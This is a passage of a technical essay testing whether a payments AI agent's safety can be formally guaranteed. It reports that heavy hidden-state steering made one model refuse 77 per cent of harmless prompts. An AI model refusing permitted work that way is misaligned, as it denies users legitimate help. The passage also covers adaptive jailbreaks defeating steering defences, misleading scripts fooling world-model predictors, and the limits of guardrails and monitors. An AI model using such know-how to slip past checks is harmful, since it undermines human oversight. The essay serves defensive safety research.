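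*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to large language models. A model first selects the most important words, and the certificate applies to that shortened text. The software then replaces the hidden words with words of similar meaning, because a text full of gaps is hard to classify, and discards results whose meaning seems to have changed.

These steps make the guarantee harder to interpret. Changing one word in the original email could alter which words the model treats as important, and so change several words of the shortened text. The synonyms also carry information about the words they replace, so if an attacker changes "approved" to "rejected" and the software replaces the hidden word with "refused", the change still influences the vote. Accounting for that influence would require a larger allowance, but the formula in *CluCERT* can only reduce it, because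 it multiplies Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 for the stability of the replacements.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words instead of hiding them. Two texts that differ by a few edits often become identical after random deletions, so the certificates cover inserted and removed tokens as well as replacements. Longer texts can lose a larger share of their tokens and stay readable, so *AdaptDel* raises the deletion rate for them. In some cases the typical number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This gain is smaller than it sounds, because in a text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, allowing five more replacements increases the number of covered texts by about that much.

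*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) handles inputs that combine text with continuous data. Its certificate holds when an attacker controls at most a set number of tokens at the end of the text and moves the continuous part by at most a set distance.

All these certificates count changes without regard to meaning. Suppose a smoothed classifier labels "You may pay this invoice" as permission to pay, and a certificate guarantees that the label survives any single insertion. Then the classifier also labels "You may not pay this invoice" as permission to pay, so the certificate, though correct, proves that the classifier makes a serious mistake.

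Restricting the changes to synonyms helps only if people agree on which words are synonyms. Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger of small changes with a sentence that calls an airline's response to delays "thoughtful". Replacing that word with "polite" can change a model's classification of the sentence from positive to something else. They treat this as a failure, but a passenger might well consider a polite response worse than a thoughtful one.

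A certificate also applies only to texts close to a particular one. A fraudster who writes a whole invoice can change more than three words of a genuine one. The company could compute a certificate for the forged invoice, but it would show only that slightly different forgeries would get the same answer. Certificates are useful against accidents. For example, if the agent chooses among 256 approved suppliers, a certificate for a few edits can show that a scanning error in the invoice would not have changed the choice.

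### Measuring distance inside the model

One could also use the model itself to determine which texts are close. Before a transformer scores the next token, it compresses the text so far into a single list of numbers. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two texts have nearby lists, the model assigns similar probabilities to the possible next tokens. The paper measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the sets are identical. For a transformer, this divergence is at most 2L times the distance between the lists, where L is the length of the longest token embedding.

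Even a small divergence can allow a large change in the probability of a rare event. A divergence of 0.001 allows the probability of one token to rise from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10,000. If that token begins a payment to a thief, the new rate is about 200 times what the seller's guarantee permits for each payment. The distance between two texts also depends on how the model represents them. If the model misclassifies a forged invoice as genuine, its internal representations of the forgery and a genuine invoice may well be close together.

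### Steering hidden states with barrier functions

In physical control, a barrier function keeps a machine within a safe set of states. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers compute for each token. The method, BarrierSteer, aims to prevent harmful answers without retraining the model.

The method starts with questions and answers that people or automated classifiers have labelled as safe or unsafe. For each token of an answer, the software records the hidden state at the model's twentieth layer. Every state gets the label of the whole answer, so even a harmless opening such as "Here is an overview" counts as unsafe if instructions for a weapon follow. A small neural network b then learns to output non-negative values for the safe states and negative values for the unsafe ones. The safe set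 consists of all states where b is non-negative.

A barrier function also requires equations of motion, which for the car came from mechanics. BarrierSteer takes the difference between the last two hidden states as the state's direction of motion, and assumes that it can change this motion in any way. Tran and colleagues claim only that this holds approximately for one step, and they repeat the calculation at each token.

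If the current state h violates the barrier, the software looks for the movement u closest to the original that satisfies

(slope of b at h) · u + α·b(h) ≥ 0.

The method replaces the hidden state with the corrected one, and the model continues from there. A formula gives u directly, so the correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token. SaP, an earlier method that limits hidden states to a region with flat boundaries, takes 191 milliseconds with its usual search. Several barriers can also be combined. On one test, the rate of harmful answers was 22.8 per cent without steering, 4.7 per cent on average with a single barrier, and 0.9 per cent with 14 barriers for different kinds of harm.

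Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on four small open models. Nine attacks used fixed methods, and an adaptive attack searched for prompts that defeated the defended model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Fixed attacks, undefended | Fixed attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53.0% |
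| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

The defence performs very well against the fixed attacks, but it was trained on data from the same nine attack methods, though with different harmful requests. It was not trained on the adaptive attack, which still succeeded against Gemma about half the time, with large differences between runs. On Qwen, stronger steering reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to under 3 per cent, but the model then refused 77 per cent of the harmless prompts in a test of excessive caution, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56 to 38 per cent. Even at the normal steering setting, Qwen's score on school mathematics fell from 25 to 13 per cent.

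The paper's theorem shows that, if the assumptions about motion hold, each correction satisfies the learned barrier's condition, so a safe state stays safe and an unsafe one moves back towards the safe set. Tran and colleagues state that this guarantee depends on the barrier capturing the intended property, and that it doesn't extend to the generated text in the worst case. When an attack succeeds, either the barrier classified a harmful state as safe or the assumptions about motion were wrong. BarrierSteer is a promising defence, but its theorem doesn't limit how often harmful text appears.

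### What a bound for language would need

Control engineers also use simplified internal states, and they have worked out when a guarantee about those states carries over to the real machine. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers an encoder that compresses a machine's full state into a shorter list of numbers, and a model that predicts how this list changes. Let γ be the largest error in the predicted motion over all relevant states. If the barrier function has a Lipschitz bound L, its value in the real system can fall below zero by at most Lγ/α. An engineer can add that amount as a safety margin.

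In one of their examples, two cars have to stay at least 4.5 units apart. The full system has six state variables and the simplified one has three. Disturbances that the simplified model leaves out can change the speed by at most 1, L is 1 and α is 2, so the error can reduce the distance between the cars by at most 0.5 units. A controller designed to keep the cars 5 units apart is therefore safe. The error is harder to bound for a cart that balances a pole, even though that system has only four state variables. Lutkus and colleagues estimated γ on a grid of points and acknowledge that this doesn't rigorously verify the system.

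The encoder must also separate safe states from unsafe ones. If a safe state and an unsafe state of the machine produce the same short list, Lutkus and colleagues exclude that list from the safe set.

A comparable result for a language model would need a value of γ that holds for every text. Because the network is a known program, one could find γ for a single text by computing the hidden state that follows each of 50,000 possible next tokens and comparing it with the predicted one. But no one could repeat this for every possible text, so the result would require proving a general bound. The known Lipschitz bounds for capable transformers are far too large to help.

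The condition on the encoder is a more basic obstacle. Suppose a genuine supplier and a thief who has taken over the supplier's account send invoices with identical text. The model computes the same hidden states for both, so no barrier on those states can separate the two invoices. A safe set that met the condition would exclude those states, and the agent would have to refuse the genuine invoice too. A better network can't solve this, because the text doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two cases.

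### Premise (c) and the payments agent

Premise (c) can't support the seller's guarantee. Nobody has proved a Lipschitz bound for a capable language model that is small enough to extend test results to new invoices. A small bound would also be undesirable for some changes, since the agent should respond sharply to an added "not" or a different order number. The company can obtain certificates that a few stray characters won't change which supplier the agent chooses, but these protect against accidents more than against fraud.

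The remaining option is to use exact comparisons, which don't rely on smoothness, wherever a small difference matters. Ordinary code can look up the order number, check the amount, and reject any difference, however small. International bank account numbers similarly include two check digits, chosen so that changing any single digit makes the number invalid. A bank's software can then reject the payment instead of sending it to a stranger.

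Such rules still compare the invoice only with the company's own records. Whether a payment that passes them settles the debt depends on how well the agent's world model matches reality, which is premise (d).

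## Validating a learned model of the agent's environment

An engineer can calculate a braking distance from equations of motion, but no such equations predict what happens after a company sends a bank transfer. The bank may delay it, the supplier may dispute the amount, or a thief may already control the account. Without equations, developers train a model on records of past events or ask a language model to write one. Premise (d), that predicted consequences match real ones, is then a claim about that learned model.

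Yu points out that a simulator built from physical equations may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalises to new cases.

### Running, predicting and leaving nothing out

A world model can meet three standards of increasing strength. It runs if software can execute it without contradictions, such as outcome probabilities that don't add up to 1. It predicts well on average if it is usually right about cases like those in its test data. It is a sound over-approximation if it never rules out anything that can happen.

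Suppose a model predicts that every transfer to an approved account reaches the supplier. If a thief controls the account in 1 payment out of 10,000, the model is right 99.99 per cent of the time. But it is unsound because it assumes that theft never happens, so a proof in this model that no money goes astray is worthless. A sound model would have to allow that a thief may control any approved account, and nobody could prove the guarantee in that model. A model that is accurate on average can support a statistical claim about similar payments, but a worst-case guarantee needs a sound one.

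A model that is accurate on average can also be wrong about the actions an agent chooses when it uses the model to plan. Suppose the agent compares 1,000 actions and the model wrongly rates ten bad ones above all the others. The model is right about 99 per cent of the actions, but an agent that takes the highest-rated action will choose one of those ten. Yu's survey describes this effect and also warns that a model trained to predict rewards may discard facts that matter for safety. For example, a model that predicts payment costs may represent two suppliers identically even though one changed its bank details yesterday.

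### World models written by language models

Writing a formal model by hand for every new situation is impractical. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do it instead. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash to turn written scenarios into partially observable stochastic games. Such a game specifies the participants, the possible states, the actions each participant can take, the probability of each result and what each participant can observe.

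The benchmark has 44 scenarios. Ten are toy environments for testing the scoring method, and nine are simple games for which the researchers wrote reference models. Another 11 describe open-ended situations, such as sharing scarce resources. The remaining 14 depend on local customs. In one, a robot in Riyadh arranges the seating for a corporate dinner where the host wants mixed tables and the venue prefers to separate men and women.

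Each language model wrote each of the nine games three times, producing 135 game models. Of these, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference. Structural agreement averaged 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Opus 5 passed every mechanical check but had the lowest average agreement, 0.17, mainly because it added too much. In one game, it included bids that the instructions explicitly excluded and wrote a model with 101 states, although the reference was compact.

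Repeating the request didn't reliably expose such errors. All three attempts were equivalent to one another in 15 of the 45 combinations of language model and game, but they matched the reference in only 4 of those. In the other 11, the language model made the same error all three times.

The agreement score penalises both additions and omissions, but only omissions make a model unsound. The generated games reproduced on average between 31 and 56 per cent of the reference structure, depending on the language model. In the open-ended situations, four of the five language models mostly omitted expected elements.

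These scores may overstate the errors. For example, one model might represent a bank holding and then releasing a transfer as one step, and another might represent it as two. Both may be reasonable, but the method would lower the score for the difference in detail. The method can also miss differences, because it compares the games only up to three steps from the start. Human annotators have not yet judged the open-ended models, and the study didn't measure whether the differences would lead to worse plans.

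It does show that the easier checks miss a great deal. All 135 game models passed an automated checklist of required and forbidden content. In the scenarios about customs, adding the name of the country barely affected the checklist scores but often changed the model's structure. For one workplace scenario, Llama wrote a model with 8 states when the country was India and 16 when it was the United States. Djaffal and colleagues don't call this bias, because nobody has yet established whether the changes were justified. Still, adding a country's name could change the result of a proof about which states an agent can reach.

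### Predictions under attack

Some learned models predict what a command will do to a computer, so that an agent can check the command before running it. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) examines how an attacker could exploit such models. In its opening example, a script deletes everything in a folder whose location it reads from a setting called `GITHUB_WORKSPACE`. The model predicts what would happen if the setting existed, as it does on the servers where such scripts usually run. The setting is missing on the agent's machine, so the script deletes system programs instead.

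They used a free language model to write 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven kinds of difficulty. They then compared the predictions of two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, with what happened when they ran the scripts in a sandbox. A prediction of the output counted as correct only if it matched exactly. The table shows how often each model was right:

| Kind of script | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
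|---|---|---|
| Contains misleading instructions | 96% | 55% |
| Resembles a familiar program but differs | 91% | 31% |
| Takes long to compute | 48% | 31% |
| Depends on recent software changes | 41% | 9% |
| Depends on chance or timing | 31% | 9% |
| Produces very long output | 25% | 16% |
| Depends on the outside environment | 5% | 11% |

The paper's headline figure, that attackers can cause wrong predictions up to 95 per cent of the time, comes from the last row. Many of these errors would be harmless, such as a wrong guess at the current time. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted whether a script's exit code would show success or failure 91 per cent of the time. The researchers also didn't demonstrate a complete attack on a working agent, and they knew of no public agent that relied on such a model.

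The pattern of errors is more worrying than the 95 per cent figure, because both models were biased towards predicting success. When scripts ran out of time or memory, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exit code correctly in 49 per cent of cases and Code World Model in 1 per cent. In a separate test, both underestimated the running time in 95 per cent of cases, often predicting less than a second for scripts that ran for tens of minutes.

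Imgrund and colleagues distinguish faults that training could remove from those that are likely to persist. A better model could learn to ignore misleading comments, but it can't work out from a script whether a network connection exists on a machine it hasn't examined. They recommend looking up such facts before the prediction and making the real run use the same values. The payments agent would need to look up who controls an account today, because it can't learn that from an invoice.

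### Guardrails that look ahead

A predictive guardrail uses a world model to forecast the consequences of an agent's next action, then warns the agent or blocks the action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could request a prediction but were free to ignore it, and agents whose actions were checked by a guard that could send them back for revision. They tested four models as the agent on digital office work and simulated household tasks. The office score measures, from 0 to 100, how well the agent kept to its permitted tools, data and information flows. The household score is the percentage of runs confirmed as both successful and safe.

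| Acting model | Office: none | Office: optional | Office: enforced | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

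Enforced checks raised the office score for every model, which is a better result than the paper's title suggests. In the household tasks, they helped only Gemini. The checks also used about 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction in the office tasks, and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. GLM's score for completing office tasks fell from 85.7 to 77.3.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a prediction in the household tasks, yet its score was 5.5 points lower when it had the option. Either having the option changed its behaviour, or the scores vary by that much between runs.

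Zhao and colleagues next tested seven models' predictions on recorded runs. When most actions were safe, a model could have high overall accuracy and still fail to detect the risky ones. Several models also detected far fewer risks when they had to predict more than one action ahead.

One experiment replaced the predictions with faulty ones. With Qwen3.5-27B in the office tasks, substituting irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5. Reversing the predictions gave the highest safety score, 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does very little rarely breaks a rule, so a higher safety score is weak evidence that a guardrail's predictions are correct. A buyer should ask for results from the same test with scrambled predictions.

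Accurate predictions didn't solve the problem either. When Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a separate sandbox and reported the real result, the safety score was 84.7, about the same as with the learned predictions. Violations still occurred later in the runs. They conclude that a guardrail also has to turn its predictions into safer decisions.

### Assumptions in place of physical law

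The proposals for making learned models trustworthy replace physical law with assumptions about data, candidate theories or human judgement.

One approach is to measure how far a simplified model departs from the environment. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* acknowledges that current estimates of this error often assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored environment. It gives the example of a delivery robot that trained in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The robot's model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The paper proposes updating the error estimates as the robot collects data and treating poorly explored routes as uncertified. That is sensible for a warehouse robot, which can recognise a new route. A language-model agent that handles payments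 may not recognise a forged invoice as unfamiliar, because it can look like a routine one.

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025; earlier version named Pro2Guard) learns a simpler kind of model from recordings of an agent's behaviour. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is a state. The software counts how often the agent moves from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities. In one example, 31 of 184 moves from the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, a probability of about 17 per cent. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The software uses this model to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if it falls below a chosen threshold.

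On household tasks, stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 reduced unsafe runs from 40.6 to 2.6 per cent, but completed tasks fell from 59.4 to 10.4 per cent. When the agent was warned instead, 14.1 per cent of runs were unsafe and 47.7 per cent were completed. A second test used driving software that contains no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the warning system gave no false alarms and warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold the system also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

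With enough recordings, a statistical theorem limits how far the calculated probability can be from the true one. To keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, Wang and Wei need between 185 and 1,016 recordings for the single property that the monitor checks. A stronger guarantee that covers many properties requires between 530 and 100,000 in the household tasks. Their experiments used 30 recordings, which is too few for either guarantee, so the monitor they tested was useful but not certified.

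An error of 10 points is also far too large for the payments agent. The figure of 185 agrees with a standard formula for the number of independent samples, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), where ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 1.8 million recordings, or about 150,000 years if each recording covers a month of payments. A method designed for rare events would need fewer recordings, but even the rule of three requires 2,995 error-free months.

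The theorem also doesn't test the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant. Suppose the states record only whether a supplier is approved and whether the amount matches the order. The model would then predict the same risk for a payment made one day after a change of bank details as for a payment to an account used for ten years. More recordings would give a more precise average of the two risks, but the model would still underestimate the risk of the first payment. Wang and Wei state that their bound doesn't cover an inadequate choice of states.

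Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider many possible models, which they call theories. Each starts with a prior weight, and Bayes's rule raises the weight of theories that predicted the observations well. The obvious estimate of harm is the weighted average over all theories, but they use a more cautious one. Among all theories they select the one with the largest product

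(weight of the theory) × (probability of harm according to the theory),

and take that theory's probability of harm as the bound.

Suppose a supplier has emailed new bank details, and an agent has three theories of how risky it is to pay the new account. The first has weight 0.90 and gives a probability of harm of 0.0001. The second has weight 0.09 and gives 0.02, and the third has weight 0.01 and gives 0.5. The weighted average is about 0.007, so an agent that uses it and tolerates a risk of 1 per cent would pay. The cautious method instead selects the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm. The products are 0.00009, 0.0018 and 0.005, so it selects the third theory and gives a risk of 0.5. If that theory is true, the average is about seventy times too low.

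The paper proves that, for independent observations from a fixed distribution, the cautious figure is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm, because the true theory's weight tends towards 1 as the data accumulate. The general theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and until then the figure can be too low. If the third theory's weight were 0.001 instead of 0.01, its product would be only 0.0005, so the method would select the second theory and report a risk of 0.02. The paper also derives bounds for data that aren't independent, but these hold only with a stated probability, and a higher probability generally means a looser bound.

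In place of physical law, Bengio and colleagues' method relies on the assumption that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior weight above zero. If it isn't, independent data will favour the candidates statistically closest to the truth. Such a candidate could fit ordinary payments almost perfectly and still be wrong about a rare fraud. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to compute the weights for realistic models. Their method still improves on trusting a single learned model, because it can block an action when plausible theories disagree.

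The largest public programme in this area is Safeguarded AI, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified gatekeepers. Its programme director revised the plan in May 2026. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for modelling and proof, and chose cybersecurity as its first application.

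This choice favours a domain where programming languages and processor designs supply exact rules, but the programme also hopes to extend its methods to power grids, supply chains and scientific models. For subjects such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. That goal is reasonable, but a consistent model of an economy can still be wrong. According to the thesis, as AI takes over writing proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme funds tools that help people examine them. Outside software, the programme therefore relies on people to recognise false assumptions.

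### Extracting a model from the agent

If a capable agent must already understand its environment, perhaps one could obtain the world model from the agent itself. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that supports part of this idea. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to n steps, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From the agent's choices alone, one can then estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state. The error is at most

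√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, one could ask it to attempt an action 100 times and aim for either at most 60 successes or more than 60. A competent agent prefers the goal it is more likely to achieve. By varying the cutoff of 60 and noting where the agent's preference changes, one can infer how likely the agent thinks a single attempt is to succeed.

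The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, fixed probabilities and no hidden information, and that every state can be reached from every other. These assumptions fit a board game better than a payments office, where the agent can't observe who controls an account, fraud rates change, and a company that has lost its money may be unable to return to its earlier state.

The error bound is also weakest, relative to P, for rare events. Suppose P is 5 in 10 million, the error rate that the seller's guarantee permits per payment. If an agent performs perfectly on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate of P can still be off by as much as 0.0001, or 200 times P. To reduce the possible error to P, the agent would have to perform perfectly on goals of up to about 4 million steps. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, doesn't need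 to learn every unlikely event. They also prove that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to learn any of these probabilities.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, which is encouraging for research on what agents know. But the accuracy guarantee depends on the agent's success in the real environment. Someone has to establish that success first, and the evidence needed to do so is missing for rare fraud.

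Without validation, the extracted model may be only an accurate record of the agent's mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts consistently with its own beliefs, the extraction procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. An agent that believes every emailed change of bank details is genuine would yield a model in which such emails carry no risk. Extraction could still help an auditor find this belief and test it.

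### Validating the model and settling premise (d)

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* argues that the need for validation should depend on what people use a model for, not on its type. Its questions include what the model must represent for that use, where it stops being reliable and who can halt the system if the evidence proves inadequate. For the payments agent, an auditor could proceed as follows:

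1. List every prediction that the proof takes from the model. "The bank debits our account", "the money arrives at this account number" and "the supplier controls this account" are three separate claims.
2. Ask what makes each claim true. The company can check the first against its bank statement. The third depends on other people's conduct.
3. Search for missing outcomes. Replay all past payments and known frauds at other companies, and check that the model allows each result. A single real event that the model rules out proves it unsound, though passing this test doesn't prove it sound.
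4. Test predictions on payments made after the training data ended, and report harmful cases separately. If the records contain 12 misdirected payments and the model flags all 12, this shows at 95 per cent confidence only that it detects at least 78 per cent of similar ones.
5. Let the agent plan with the model, and let testers attack it. Compare predictions with results for the actions the agent chooses, since those are where the model's errors matter most.
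6. State the conditions under which the evidence applies, such as the bank, the currencies and the types of supplier. Outside them, a person should decide.

The company can establish the part of premise (d) about its own records and how the bank handles account numbers. It can read the rules, test the connection and compare each day's transfers with the statement. A learned model adds little here, because ordinary software can represent these facts directly.

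Premise (d) remains unproved for the claim that a transfer settles a debt to the right supplier. No evaluation has shown that a learned model is a sound over-approximation of such an environment, and the statistical methods would need far more data than the company will ever have. The seller may report how often the model's predictions were right and under what conditions, but the company should treat the claim as an assumption with a measured past error rate. How long that error rate stays relevant depends on what suppliers and fraudsters do next, which premise (e) covers.

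## Bounding what people and markets will do

No equation predicts what a supplier or a thief will do next. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to prove things about people without predicting them, which is to model them by nondeterminism. The world model contains a set B of possible behaviours, with no probabilities attached, and the verifier has to prove the specification for every member. If ε is the permitted risk, the proof must show that

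P(harm, given behaviour b) ≤ ε for every b in B.

An ordinary probabilistic model averages over behaviours, so it requires knowing how common each one is. Here, the set B only has to include every possible behaviour. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian. In his original plan for the Safeguarded AI programme, David Dalrymple calls for a modelling language that can express both Knightian and probabilistic uncertainty.

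The braking proof assumed only that the driver ahead could brake no harder than the grip of the tyres permits. A limit on what a supplier's employee might do has to come from somewhere else.

### How large the set has to be

Suppose B allows a clerk at a supplier to do anything. The clerk can then email the details of a private account from the supplier's real mailbox and confirm them when the company telephones. The company receives exactly the messages that an honest change of bank would produce. If the agent accepts honest changes, it will accept this one too, and the probability of harm is 1. That probability can be guaranteed to be below 1 only if the agent refuses every change of bank details.

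The seller could narrow B by assuming that two employees must approve any change and that they never collude. The proof may then succeed, but it covers only suppliers who stay within B. If the company has 256 approved suppliers and wants the total risk of a supplier leaving B to stay below 1 in 1,000 a month, each supplier may leave B in at most 1 month out of 256,000, or about once in 21,000 years. Ten years of records with no departures would cover 30,720 supplier-months. If no collusion went undetected in that time, the rule of three would put the upper limit on each supplier's monthly risk at about 1 in 10,000, which is still 25 times too high.

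### What Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann disagree about

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework moves the problem into the world model without solving it, since its developers must now convince everyone that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the dangers and asking directly why each would or wouldn't arise.

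Ammann replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its value. Like Dalrymple and colleagues, Ammann added that every safety method depends on assumptions, and that people can audit those that are explicit. If the world departs from the model, a monitor can detect this and switch the system to a more cautious policy.

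Hatfield-Dodds answered that it was "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations could be feasible without being vacuous. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that nobody who believed they had a guarantee would need a monitor. Another critic asked how one would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

Ammann's distinction answers the complaint that the world is too complicated to predict, since nobody has to forecast what each clerk will do. It doesn't answer the complaint about moving the problem, because someone still has to show that the temperature stays below 50. Physics and measurements can show that, but the matching claim for the clerk is that there will be at most one departure in 21,000 years.

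Making assumptions explicit is more useful than Hatfield-Dodds allows. A set of permitted behaviours is a threat model in formal notation, so the two proposals start with the same work. But people can audit an assumption without being able to confirm it. For example, anyone can read "the two employees never collude" and doubt it, but the company has no way to find out whether it is true.

The guarantee holds only under certain conditions, so it makes sense to monitor them, just as the company compares file hashes before each batch of payments. But the remark about monitors overlooks that a monitor helps only if it can detect a departure from those conditions before the harm occurs. A thermometer can do this, but when two colluding employees confirm false bank details, every message looks normal and a monitor reading the messages would miss the collusion.

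A stronger claim needs better-supported assumptions, so Ammann's point that all methods rest on assumptions doesn't answer the objection. A team that attacks an agent for a month and reports no failures also relies on assumptions, but it doesn't certify a risk of 1 in 1,000.

The two sides largely agree about individual people. Ammann concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individuals' actions, unless something like the law of large numbers evens them out, and that it isn't promising for chatbots. The original Safeguarded AI plan likewise looks for applications that are known and predictable in principle. One candidate is the electricity grid, where total demand matters more than any one customer. The approach suits the payments agent poorly, because a single dishonest clerk can break the seller's guarantee.

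### Regularities that might narrow the set

Accounting identities are the most reliable regularities in economic life. By definition, a company's closing balance equals its opening balance plus its receipts minus its payments. Checking this identity can reveal a missing record, but not a theft recorded as a payment to a supplier, because the books still balance.

A budget constraint limits people's spending to what they own or can borrow. If the bank refuses overdrafts, an account holding 50,000 can't lose 60,000. The same constraint does little to stop thieves, since a forged invoice costs almost nothing to send.

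Laws and contracts forbid conduct but do not make it impossible. A contract can require two signatures to change bank details and specify who bears the loss if a supplier ignores the requirement. But if B contains only lawful behaviour, it leaves out people who break the law, and they are the people the guarantee is about.

A large group can be predictable even when its members aren't. If each of 2,000 invoices has an independent 10 per cent chance of arriving late, about 200 will be late, and in 95 per cent of months the number will be within about 27 of that. This range depends heavily on the invoices being independent. A correlation of only 0.01 between every pair raises the standard deviation from 13 to 61, so two standard deviations grow from 27 invoices to about 120. A postal strike or a fault in shared invoicing software could easily cause that much correlation.

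### When relying on a regularity changes it

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of past data to predict the effects of new economic policies. He argued that the data recorded how people had behaved under the old policies, and that people change their behaviour when they expect the policy to change. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, also applies to invoices. Suppose the company's records show that forged invoices nearly always come from recently created email addresses, so the company lets the agent pay automatically when the address is more than a year old. Thieves now have a reason to break into old mailboxes, and those who can will send their invoices from there, so the pattern in the records will no longer be a reliable guide.

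Machine learning researchers call this effect performative prediction, a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that people produce when a system uses the rule θ. A company that keeps retraining its rule on the latest data changes the data each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the rule converges if the measure of error is well behaved and D isn't too sensitive to θ. The second condition is another Lipschitz bound, here on people's reactions, and it requires that moving θ by a distance d moves D(θ) by at most εd for a small enough ε.

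Suppose the company reviews every invoice above a limit θ, and each month sets θ to the average size of the forged invoices it has discovered, including those it paid. Thieves respond to the limit, so that the average forgery is

1,000 + 0.5 × θ.

Starting from 10,000, the limit falls to 6,000, then 4,000, then 3,000, and approaches 2,000. At 2,000, the company's prediction is correct and retraining no longer changes it. But if forgeries are spread evenly around their average, half of them are still below the limit, so they escape review and the company pays the thieves.

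Nobody can derive ε for thieves the way an engineer derives a bound from equations of motion. Thieves may also react abruptly, for example by all switching to another kind of fraud when a new check makes one kind unprofitable.

The Lucas critique doesn't apply to accounting identities, because they don't depend on anyone's choices. Spending limits hold for as long as a bank's software enforces them. Legal limits are less reliable where someone can gain by breaking them unnoticed. Statistical regularities are most reliable where nobody profits from changing them, as with the rate of accidental typing errors in invoices. The rate at which forgeries come from old email addresses is less reliable, because forgers can profit from changing it.

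### An exchange that keeps its rule while a lender loses

Markets that run on software can have rules that no trader can break. A constant-product exchange is a program that holds reserves of two assets and lets anyone swap one for the other, as long as the product of the reserves stays the same. Suppose it holds 1,000 coins and 2,000,000 dollars, so the product is 2 billion. The price of a coin is the ratio of the reserves, 2,000 dollars.

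Someone now adds 1,000,000 dollars. Ignoring fees, the exchange must keep

2,000,000,000 / 3,000,000 ≈ 667 coins,

so the buyer receives 333. The price is now 3,000,000 / 667, or 4,500 dollars. In general, a purchase that increases the dollar reserve by a fraction f multiplies the price by (1 + f)², which here is 1.5² = 2.25.

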